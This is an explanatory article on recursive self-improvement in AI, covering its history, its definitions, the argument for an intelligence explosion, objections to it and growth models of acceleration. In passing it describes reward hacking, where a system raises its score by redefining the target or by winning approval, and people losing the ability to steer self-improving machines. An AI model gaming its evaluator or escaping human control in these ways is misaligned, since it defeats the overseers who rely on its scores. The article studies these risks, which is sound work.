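# Recursive self-improvement through machine learning: can an AI that learns its own programs outperform people at any task?

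## What it means for a machine to learn and change its own programs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves the process that produces its improvements, so that each gain can help produce the next. Those who expect it argue that machines that learn have overtaken people at one task after another, and that programming is a task like the others. A machine that learned to program well enough could debug and rewrite its own software, and would then be better able to do so again. Many who accept this reasoning expect a turning point after which the machine's own work drives its progress, and some expect it eventually to choose its own tasks. People might then lose the ability to steer or stop such machines, which is why the question has drawn attention well outside computer science.

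### Programs that people write and programs that training finds

An engineer can filter junk mail by writing rules. For example, a message might get two points if it contains the word "lottery" and one for each exclamation mark, and lose three if the sender is in the address book. Any message with more than four points goes to the junk folder. The engineer chooses every number, and when senders start writing "l0ttery" with a zero, someone has to notice and add a rule.

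The other way is to collect ten thousand messages that users have already marked as junk or not junk, and let a computer find the points for each word. The filter still adds up the points, but they all start at zero. A training procedure takes one message, compares the filter's answer with the user's mark, and slightly shifts the points for the words in that message in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this for every message, going through the whole pile many times, and the points for "l0ttery" rise even though nobody thought of that spelling.

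Those learned numbers are the filter's weights. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, may have billions of them, arranged in layers that feed one another, and few individual weights have a meaning as plain as "points for lottery". A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, including program code. The training procedure that adjusts the weights and the code that runs the finished network are still ordinary software, and an AI that is good at programming can edit them directly, as a human programmer would. Its weights are much harder to edit by hand, and the practical way to change them is more training.

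### How to tell an improvement from a mere change

A machine that changes itself needs a way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. A verifier scores proposed solutions automatically. It can be a test suite that runs a program on known cases, a timer, or a checker that goes through a mathematical proof line by line. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

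A system can fit itself to its practice tasks without learning to handle new ones. A junk mail filter trained on ten thousand messages could get them all right by memorising them, then fail on new mail. To check for this, an engineer can train it on eight thousand messages and keep two thousand back as a held-out test. But the test becomes less reliable each time she uses it to choose between versions. If she tries a hundred versions and keeps whichever does best on the two thousand, she starts selecting partly for luck on those particular messages. A system that improves itself by trying many versions runs into the same problem sooner.

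Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, include this dependence in their definition, by which a system improves itself when it helps to produce a version of itself or its outputs that is better according to some evaluator. They surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the available evaluation signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a system's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that the self-improvement demonstrated so far gets weaker further down the ranking. This is their interpretation of a very young literature (74 per cent of the papers appeared in 2026), and no experiment supports the ranking as a whole.

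### Four things a system might change

An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and standing instructions. The scaffold lets the model take a series of actions, such as editing files and running code. An agent trying to improve its performance could change any of four things.

| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts | Self-improvement? | Recursive? |
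|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The agent rereads a program it has drafted and fixes a bug | Until the task ends | Only in a loose sense | No |
| Scaffold | The agent rewrites its own instructions or tools | Until the next rewrite | Yes | If the new scaffold makes for better rewrites |
| Weights | The model trains on its own solutions that passed a verifier | As long as the model is in use | Yes | If the retrained model helps to produce a further gain |
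| Training procedure | The agent writes a better training algorithm | Into every model that the algorithm trains | Yes, if one counts a successor as the same system | The clearest case, provided the successors carry on |

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates local improvement, which is lost when the episode ends, from persistent adaptation, which carries over into later work. It reserves the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) says a recursive system has to become "better at getting better". He also describes a more basic level, self-modification without improvement, such as a computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection.

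Ordinary machine learning does not meet that standard. If the engineer retrains her junk filter every night on new mail, its weights may improve for years, but a fixed procedure makes all the improvements and the filter contributes nothing to that procedure. It is also not enough for a program to work on its own code. Yampolskiy considers a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, and supposes that someone runs it on itself. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. In his view, extra memory doesn't qualify either, unless the system has engineered a faster kind of memory for itself.

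A system might also change its verifier, which the table leaves out. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria. Nearly all the papers they surveyed belong to the bounded kind. The danger of letting a system change the criteria is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The junk filter, for example, could easily get a perfect score if it could redefine "junk". Reward hacking can also happen with a fixed verifier if the verifier has a gap.

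### From Turing's child machine to "seed AI"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a machine that could learn, because programming one by hand would take too long. He estimated that a machine able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment. The experimenter would try one child machine after another, much as evolution tries out mutations, but could also trace a weakness to its cause. Turing also thought that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its own programs to serve some purpose better, and he considered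 this possible in the near future.

Turing also explained how a machine that follows fixed rules can change its rules by learning, which still puzzles newcomers. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays in place while ordinary laws change under it. In a junk filter, the training procedure stays fixed while the weights change. In recursive self-improvement, the training procedure can change too.

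Turing expected the teacher of such a machine to know little about what went on inside it. He also compared minds to atomic piles. A stray neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical with respect to ideas. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted that he had no convincing argument either way. In 1951 he predicted more boldly that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers.

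In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician Irving John Good wrote that people could use a sufficiently good machine to design a better one, that an "explosion" would then clearly follow, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In his better-known essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion," the name still used today.

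Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in September 1966 that a self-improving program would need a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one (a verifier). Scientific American reprinted the passage in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky thought the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once that changed, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin, and he left open whether people could keep control of it.

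Attempts to build such programs did not go well. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, named self-improvement as one of seven topics for study. Reviewing the half-century that followed, Hall (2007) found in *Self-improving AI* that systems which learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while general systems "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat came closest. His program AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and his later program EURISKO could also search for new rules of thumb to guide its own searching. Both seemed to work well at first, then stopped making progress. Such disappointments gave rise to a dictum, the "bootstrap fallacy", which holds that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake. Hall did not accept it. He argued that an individual mind may reach a limit,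 but the scientific community has shown no sign of one, and a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate a whole community.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994) describes a working machine learning system that changes its own programs. The system begins by executing almost random instructions from a small general-purpose programming language. Some sequences of instructions act on the outside world, and others alter the probabilities with which the system picks its future instructions, including the instructions for making further alterations. The system measures how much reward it collects per unit of time, including time spent on learning. It keeps an alteration only as long as the rate of reward since that alteration is higher than the rate since every earlier surviving alteration and since the system started running. Otherwise it restores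 the old probabilities from a saved copy. The same mechanism therefore lets the system learn and learn how to learn. However, the tests were toy problems such as a simple maze, and the system could not change the top-level routine that decides which alterations to keep. Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

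The name "recursive self-improvement" probably came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. From 2001 on he described a "seed AI", which people would design from the outset to understand and modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with distinguishing recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself, from improvement only at some task. Yudkowsky expected the process either to stall or to accelerate explosively, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. The economist Robin Hanson expected a slow accumulation of small improvements. An encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, records both positions. It also lists neural networks among the architectures for which self-improvement would be harder than for a purpose-built seed AI, although the present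 debate is almost entirely about neural networks.

### The dispute over the term

Everyone who uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" today means some feedback in which the abilities of AI systems affect how fast AI systems improve. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of advanced AI, finds that people disagree about what else is required. Some count any such feedback, some require it to be strong enough to make progress accelerate, and others require the process to run without people.

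METR places Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk in the first camp. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) also belongs there, since he defines the term as AI systems helping to train their successors. So does *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), which requires that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised version from then on. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" is purely structural, in that AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, without any individual program having to change its own code. A definition this wide doesn't help, because, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could count as contributing to its own improvement.

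METR's example of the second camp is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who reserves the term for faster-than-exponential growth. Yampolskiy's older definition is at least as demanding, since it requires a truly recursive system's improvements to become more substantial over time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a related test based on effort instead of speed. A system shows recursive gain if the successor it helps to build needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger one from the same resources and information. This pattern must hold from each system to the next. The two tests can give different results, because progress can speed up even while each step takes more work than the last, if enough workers or machines are added.

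*When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. It adds that "we are not there yet". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations from Good onward, shows that Clark used the term in two senses that month. He called the autonomous successor the "maximalist" version and a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories the "prosaic" one. To avoid ambiguity, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" when AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction.

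Even the word "autonomy" is ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* describes replacing human AI researchers with AI researchers as the "easy" kind of self-improvement. The "hard" kind would be a system that redesigns itself beyond its weights and keeps its memories and goals. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham also quotes, distinguishes "adequacy", when machines could just barely keep a field going without people, from "parity", when losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people would.

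A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be trivially true or plainly false, depending on how the speaker defines the term. By the loosest definition it began long ago, while Favaro and Clark, who use the strictest, say it had not yet begun in June 2026. The definition that requires acceleration leaves a question that measurement could answer, so Cunningham and colleagues drop the disputed term from their technical work and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. On these definitions, full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.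 Progress could also accelerate with people still involved, if the feedback loop is strong enough.

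## The argument, premise by premise

Whatever one calls the process, the reason for expecting it is an argument in six steps.

1. A machine that learns can match or beat people at any task whose results a verifier can score.
2. A verifier can score the writing and fixing of programs.
3. The learning machine is itself a program.
4. So the machine can improve the program that does its learning.
5. The gains compound, because a better learner is also better at improving learners.
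6. The improved machine can eventually do every task, including deciding what to do next.

Step 4 follows from the first three, provided that "program" means the same thing throughout. Steps 5 and 6 need separate support, because a machine could satisfy the first four steps and then stop improving after a few rounds, like the optimiser run on its own code.

### From scored tasks to a better learner

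The claim about learning would be false if learning machines stayed below human level at some task with a sound verifier, however long they practised. This could happen where practice is scarce. A junk mail filter can learn from ten thousand marked messages in an afternoon, but a scientist who picks ten-year research programmes finds out whether a choice was right perhaps four times in a career. People manage with so little feedback because they draw on a lot of other knowledge, and only experiment can show how far machines can do the same. The theory of computation also sets limits. Yampolskiy notes that no program can solve certain problems, and that others, such as checkers, already have a perfect solution, which leaves nothing to improve. These limits do little to weaken the premise, because it requires only that machines match people, who presumably face the same limits.

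A verifier can test a program by running it and comparing the results with the right answers, but the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A payroll program may pass every test and still pay people the wrong amount in a leap year. No general method can rule out such errors, because Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid this problem, but he points to another. If one version of a system plays better chess and another plays better poker, someone has to decide which of them is the improvement.

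The premise that the learner is a program is nearly true by definition, so it proves little. The code that trains a large neural network is a small part of what produces the result. The rest includes data, chips, electricity and the people who decide what to train. If most progress comes from these other factors, a machine could become a perfect programmer and still have little effect on how fast it improves.

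Improvements to a learner also take longer to verify than bug fixes. A test suite can check a bug fix in seconds, but testing a new training method requires training a network with it, which can take weeks on expensive machines, and results on a small network may not hold for a large one. Step 4 therefore fails if testing is too slow or expensive for the machine to learn from the results. Bugs could also make it fail. Yampolskiy worries that bugs that do no immediate harm, which are hard to detect, could accumulate over generations until the system misjudges its own successors. He also suspects that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. This objection is weaker against machine learning than against hand-written AI, because training can improve a network whose workings nobody understands.

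### What "any task" can mean

The last step of the argument is a much stronger claim than the first. People sometimes support it with Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine can run any program, given a description of it. Every ordinary computer is such a machine, apart from its limited memory. So if some program can do a task, a computer with enough memory can do it.

This shows that the program exists, but not how to find it. A line of code 125 characters long is 1,000 binary digits, and there are about 10^301 strings of that length, nearly all of them useless. A method called universal search goes through the possible programs systematically and will find a better one if there is one. Yampolskiy calls it theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible. A learning machine can do only a tiny fraction of that computation, so it needs hints about where to look. It gets some from the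 score, when slightly better programs score slightly higher, and others from assumptions its designers built in.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no set of hints works on every problem. By their "no free lunch" theorems, any two search methods do equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems. To illustrate the idea with coin tosses, suppose someone has to predict the fourth toss from the first three. The sixteen possible sequences fall into eight pairs that agree on the first three tosses and differ on the fourth. Any prediction rule gets exactly one of each pair right, so every rule scores eight out of sixteen. But if only the four sequences that repeat or alternate can occur (HHHH, TTTT, HTHT and THTH), the rule "predict whatever came up two tosses ago" is always right.

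François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, cited the theorems in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the real world has patterns, so an average over all possible worlds is irrelevant to it.

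He compares prediction rules of increasing breadth. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession, after *M* heads and *N* tails, gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). It learns the bias of almost any coin within a couple of hundred tosses but, unlike a person, cannot detect that heads and tails are alternating. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable pattern and favours those that short programs can generate, would learn all these patterns, but no computer could carry it out. The broader rules lose little accuracy even when the tosses are random.

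So the theorems rule out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that beats people at every problem likely to arise in the world. They also don't establish how much computing it would take to find such a learner.

The lack of a verifier is a more practical limit. No test suite can check whether a eulogy or a constitution is good. A machine can still learn such tasks by imitating people, but imitation gives it no signal when it has done better than they do. Alternatively, engineers can train a second program to predict which answers people will approve of, and use that program as the verifier. The learner then becomes good at winning approval, which can lead to reward hacking wherever winning approval differs from doing the task well. The same problem is central to self-improvement, because a machine that is to become more intelligent in general has to test intelligence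 above its own level, which Yampolskiy regards as an unsolved problem.

Believers can answer that skill will transfer, so that a machine trained to be a superb programmer will also write good constitutions. Whether it will depends on how abilities are related. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects to ranking all minds on a single scale, and argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assumptions about others. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends talk of an intelligence explosion by arguing that intelligence need exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. This is enough to make the argument meaningful but not to make step 6 true, because step 6 covers every task and a fuzzy tendency for abilities to rise together allows exceptions. Deciding what to do next is a likely exception, because although a verifier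 can score progress towards a goal, it can score the choice of a goal only if someone has already settled what the goal is for.

### Good's inference and Chalmers's version of it

Good's shorter argument for the compounding needs no premises about scores or programming, because his ultraintelligent machine is a superhuman designer by definition. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out the consequences in *The Singularity*. The machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed the machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same goes for its successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, there will be a series of ever more intelligent machines.

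A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of the argument. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers suggests that perhaps no extension of ordinary training would produce a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better. Both doubts also apply to machines, and his original argument already had a premise addressing each.

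That argument uses three levels of intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers claims that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and AI+ to AI++ within further decades. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, resource shortages and a decision not to continue.

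His step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, meaning a way of producing intelligence that someone can easily improve to produce more of it. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as he remarks, doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is still a copy of the same brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because whoever trained the first human-level system could go on to improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

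To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. The thesis might fail if, to use Chalmers's example, the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured, because if it works on one scale it will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one.

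Partly for that reason he restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated version relies on a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. This is close to step 5 above. Like step 6, it also requires other capacities to improve along with the self-amplifying one. A machine might become ever better at writing programs that write programs, and no better at science or at making peace. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and doesn't say how large it is. He thinks the process is more likely to stop because people, or the machines themselves, choose not to build successors.

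### Whether the gains would shrink

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that the example doesn't show that design ability correlates with intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

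Thorstad himself argues that research usually gets harder as it proceeds, like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because the easy discoveries are made first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end a given amount of research achieved only an eighteenth as much as at the start. He thinks machines would face the same problem even if they were better researchers, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. He adds that one slow component can hold up a whole process. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become instantaneous and the rest get no faster, the process runs only ten times faster.

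This is good evidence against assuming that improvement stays equally easy, but weaker evidence that progress must slow down. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022 because spending on research grew fast enough to make up for its falling productivity. If machines can do research, each improvement in the machines may also enlarge the research effort. The outcome then depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, which is a question for growth models. Thorstad argues against a stronger claim, that machine intelligence will keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously impede research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge.

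He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess and Go programs. Whether the gains are linear again depends on the measure. Those ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. There is no agreed scale of intelligence that would settle which of the two to use.

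Chalmers also answers those who expect the gains to run out. He argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the upper limit of possible intelligence, and that even if it did, greater speed and numbers might still provide much of the gain. A machine, he suggests, might do in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years. But the example also supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, since much of the project consisted of building plants and waiting for them to produce material, which faster thinking could not have reduced to a second.

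### Minds, surroundings and crowds

Chollet's other objections start from the claim that a brain is only one part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language later. Mind Matters (2018) also quotes his observation that billions of human brains have come and gone without any of them designing an intelligence greater than itself.

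Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI essay that an intelligence can depend on an environment and still do well in a great many of them. People can travel to the Moon and drive cars, though evolution did not adapt them to either. He uses the game of Go to address the role of culture. Human players learn from teachers and a huge store of recorded games, and even the most talented person who had to reinvent the game alone would lose to an ordinary professional. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started without any human games, played against itself for three days, and became much stronger than any human player. Chalmers adds that if a body or a culture turns out to be essential, engineers can give the machine one.

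Go is a favourable example because its whole environment fits inside a computer and its rules are a perfect verifier. Testing whether a drug works, however, requires waiting for results from patients. Chollet is therefore right that when answers have to come from the world, the world limits how fast gains can compound, which matters for step 5. His observation about billions of brains is less convincing. Each of those people worked mostly with what one person can learn in a lifetime, whereas a language model starts with a large part of what civilisation has written down, and a company can run thousands of copies of it.

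Hanson expected many people and firms to contribute small improvements. On that view, a self-improving machine could not pull far ahead just by outdoing its own designers, since it would have to outdo everyone who contributes to the field. This is a weakness in Good's inference, because his machine surpasses any one person, but building such a machine takes a community, and surpassing each member of a community is easier than surpassing all of them together.

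One reply, from Hall, is that machines could imitate a community. The early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers, and Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, thinks it makes little practical difference whether we call such a system one agent or a hundred. But if the artificial researchers work for dozens of rival firms, the field as a whole could improve itself without any one machine pulling ahead of the rest, so Hanson's doubt about a lone runaway machine would still stand.

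Hanson also objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human societies are already becoming more intelligent and will reach superhuman levels anyway. IQ scores, for instance, rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this rate adds up to 90 points in three hundred years, far less than the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a human. He thought cultural and economic growth was more powerful, but saw no reason to expect it to produce so large a gain within centuries either.

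### Can a program add information to itself?

A more abstract objection concerns algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would generate a given program. Suppose a program writes its own successor, and the successor writes another, with no input from outside. The original program and the number *n* are enough to specify the *n*th program, and the number of digits in *n* grows with its logarithm. Yampolskiy reports a proof along these lines by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. A million rounds of self-improvement would add about twenty binary digits, which seems to leave very little room for new knowledge. Yampolskiy also sketches an argument by contradiction. If a program can write a successor that solves a problem, then it could already solve the problem by writing the successor and running it.

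The mathematics is sound, but algorithmic complexity is the wrong measure because it ignores how long a computation takes. AlphaGo Zero's final weights came from a fairly short program, the rules of Go, random numbers and a great deal of computing. If the random numbers came from a short formula, the trained system was hardly more complex, in this sense, than the untrained one, even though three days of computing separated them. The argument by contradiction has a similar flaw because it equates what a program can do now with what it could do after weeks of rewriting itself.

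Real systems can also draw on information from outside themselves. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create a machine from a higher class of computing power. Chalmers replied that the theory forbids this only if the creator is limited to its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs, and that a machine able to observe and manipulate nature might get round the limit. Ordinary systems also take in outside information whenever they read new data or run an experiment. Their progress then depends on how quickly the data and experimental results arrive, so this reply runs into Chollet's bottleneck again.

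### Three readings of the turning point

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom places the turning point at the "crossover", after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work others do on it. Other writers mean the point when AI could keep improving without any people, or the point when progress begins to accelerate on its own. Each of these can happen without the other two, as three imaginary laboratories show.

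In one hypothetical laboratory, AI systems write nearly all the code and run nearly all the experiments, while a few people choose which experiments to run. This laboratory has passed Bostrom's crossover, but its work would stall if those people left, and its yearly gains are steady. In another, five hundred people work beside twenty AI agents. The agents can do every job there, though slowly, and would keep the research going if everybody resigned. People still do most of the work, and progress isn't speeding up.

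In a third laboratory, each new generation of AI used to take people twelve months to build. The staff stays the same size, but AI does 10 per cent of the work on the next generation, then 20, 30 and 40 per cent on the three after that. If the AI's share takes almost no time, these generations take 10.8, 9.6, 8.4 and 7.2 months. If each generation is as big a step as the last, progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs, even though people still do most of the work. The acceleration can't continue indefinitely unless AI does more than half the work, but it can begin before that crossover.

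Bostrom expects the crossover to accelerate improvement, but he needs another assumption. In his model, the speed of improvement is the design effort that goes into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Thorstad points out that if effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows only at a steady percentage rate, which could be modest. To predict an explosion, Bostrom has to assume that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, but Thorstad finds that the historical evidence supports the opposite view.

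*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives rough numbers for a similar doubt. In its hypothetical laboratory of a thousand research staff, 800 look for ways to get more out of the same computing power and 200 look for entirely new approaches. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated the first kind of gain at about fourfold a year for a single company. Automating the work of the 800 would mean that AI did most of the laboratory's work. This might multiply the yearly gain by ten if the staff had lacked the time to find most of the good ideas, but increase it by only a fifth if they had already been finding most of them.

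Acceleration itself can take different forms. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is at most evidence about the crossover. Testing whether AI could manage without people would require removing the people, and detecting self-sustaining acceleration would require measuring progress while holding staff and computing power fixed.

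## Growth models of the turning point

Even without such measurements, Ray Solomonoff could calculate in 1985 what would happen if AI programs took over the work of making computers faster. Human engineers were doubling computer speed about every two years, and the first doubling by AI programs would also take two years. But the programs would then run on the faster computers, so they would work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, computing speed would pass every finite level within four years, reaching what Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

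*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* restates the model and lists factors the model leaves out: each doubling of computer speed has taken more engineers and money than the last, new chip factories take time to build, and physics eventually limits computer speed. Recent models start from the first of these problems.

### The condition for acceleration

Most of them use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

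rate of improvement = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 62 per cent faster. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* were zero, doubling the level of technology would double its yearly improvement, so its percentage growth would stay the same. If *β* is 0.5, doubling the level of technology raises its yearly improvement by only 41 per cent, so its percentage growth falls by 29 per cent. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. Jones argued that technology had still grown steadily because the number of people kept rising.

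Cunningham and colleagues apply the equation to AI by letting *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. By 2026, for example, better algorithms had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

They then add a feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes AI 0.6 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent rise in capability makes algorithms improve 0.5 per cent faster. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, 0.3. Efficiency also affects its own improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1 − *β*, or 0.5 in the example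 above. Adding this to the loop's 0.3 gives a total elasticity, *E*, of 0.8.

When efficiency rises by 1 per cent, then, its yearly improvement rises by only 0.8 per cent. Keeping the percentage growth steady would take a full 1 per cent, so growth slows down. Each advance raises the percentage growth only if *E* is above 1. Progress then accelerates with no additional people or computing power.

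The condition also determines how the doubling time of *A* changes. If the yearly improvement is proportional to *A*^*E*, the percentage growth is proportional to *A*^(*E* − 1). Each time *A* doubles, the percentage growth is multiplied by 2^(*E* − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *E* | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together | Endless series |
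|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 48 months | about 20 years | no finite total |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | no finite total |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3 months | about 6 years | about 93 months |

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) starts from the case in which AI already does all the research. Research labour is then the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run. If better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to run AI, that number rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* in Jones's equation gives *E* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. With the values used above, *E* rises from 0.5 for a fixed number of human researchers to 1.2 for AI researchers.

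In this model, a fully automated laboratory accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past records. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4, and other central estimates run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the margins of error include 1, so the past records don't show whether full automation would be enough to cause acceleration.

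### Why no real system would reach the end of the series

With *E* at 1.2, the thirty-first doubling would take less than six days and the fifty-first less than nine hours. But an improvement can help research only after a person or machine has built it into a working system, which may mean training a new network. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "generation time" for the length of one round of this loop. It proves that a quantity can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so the total stays finite however large each gain is.

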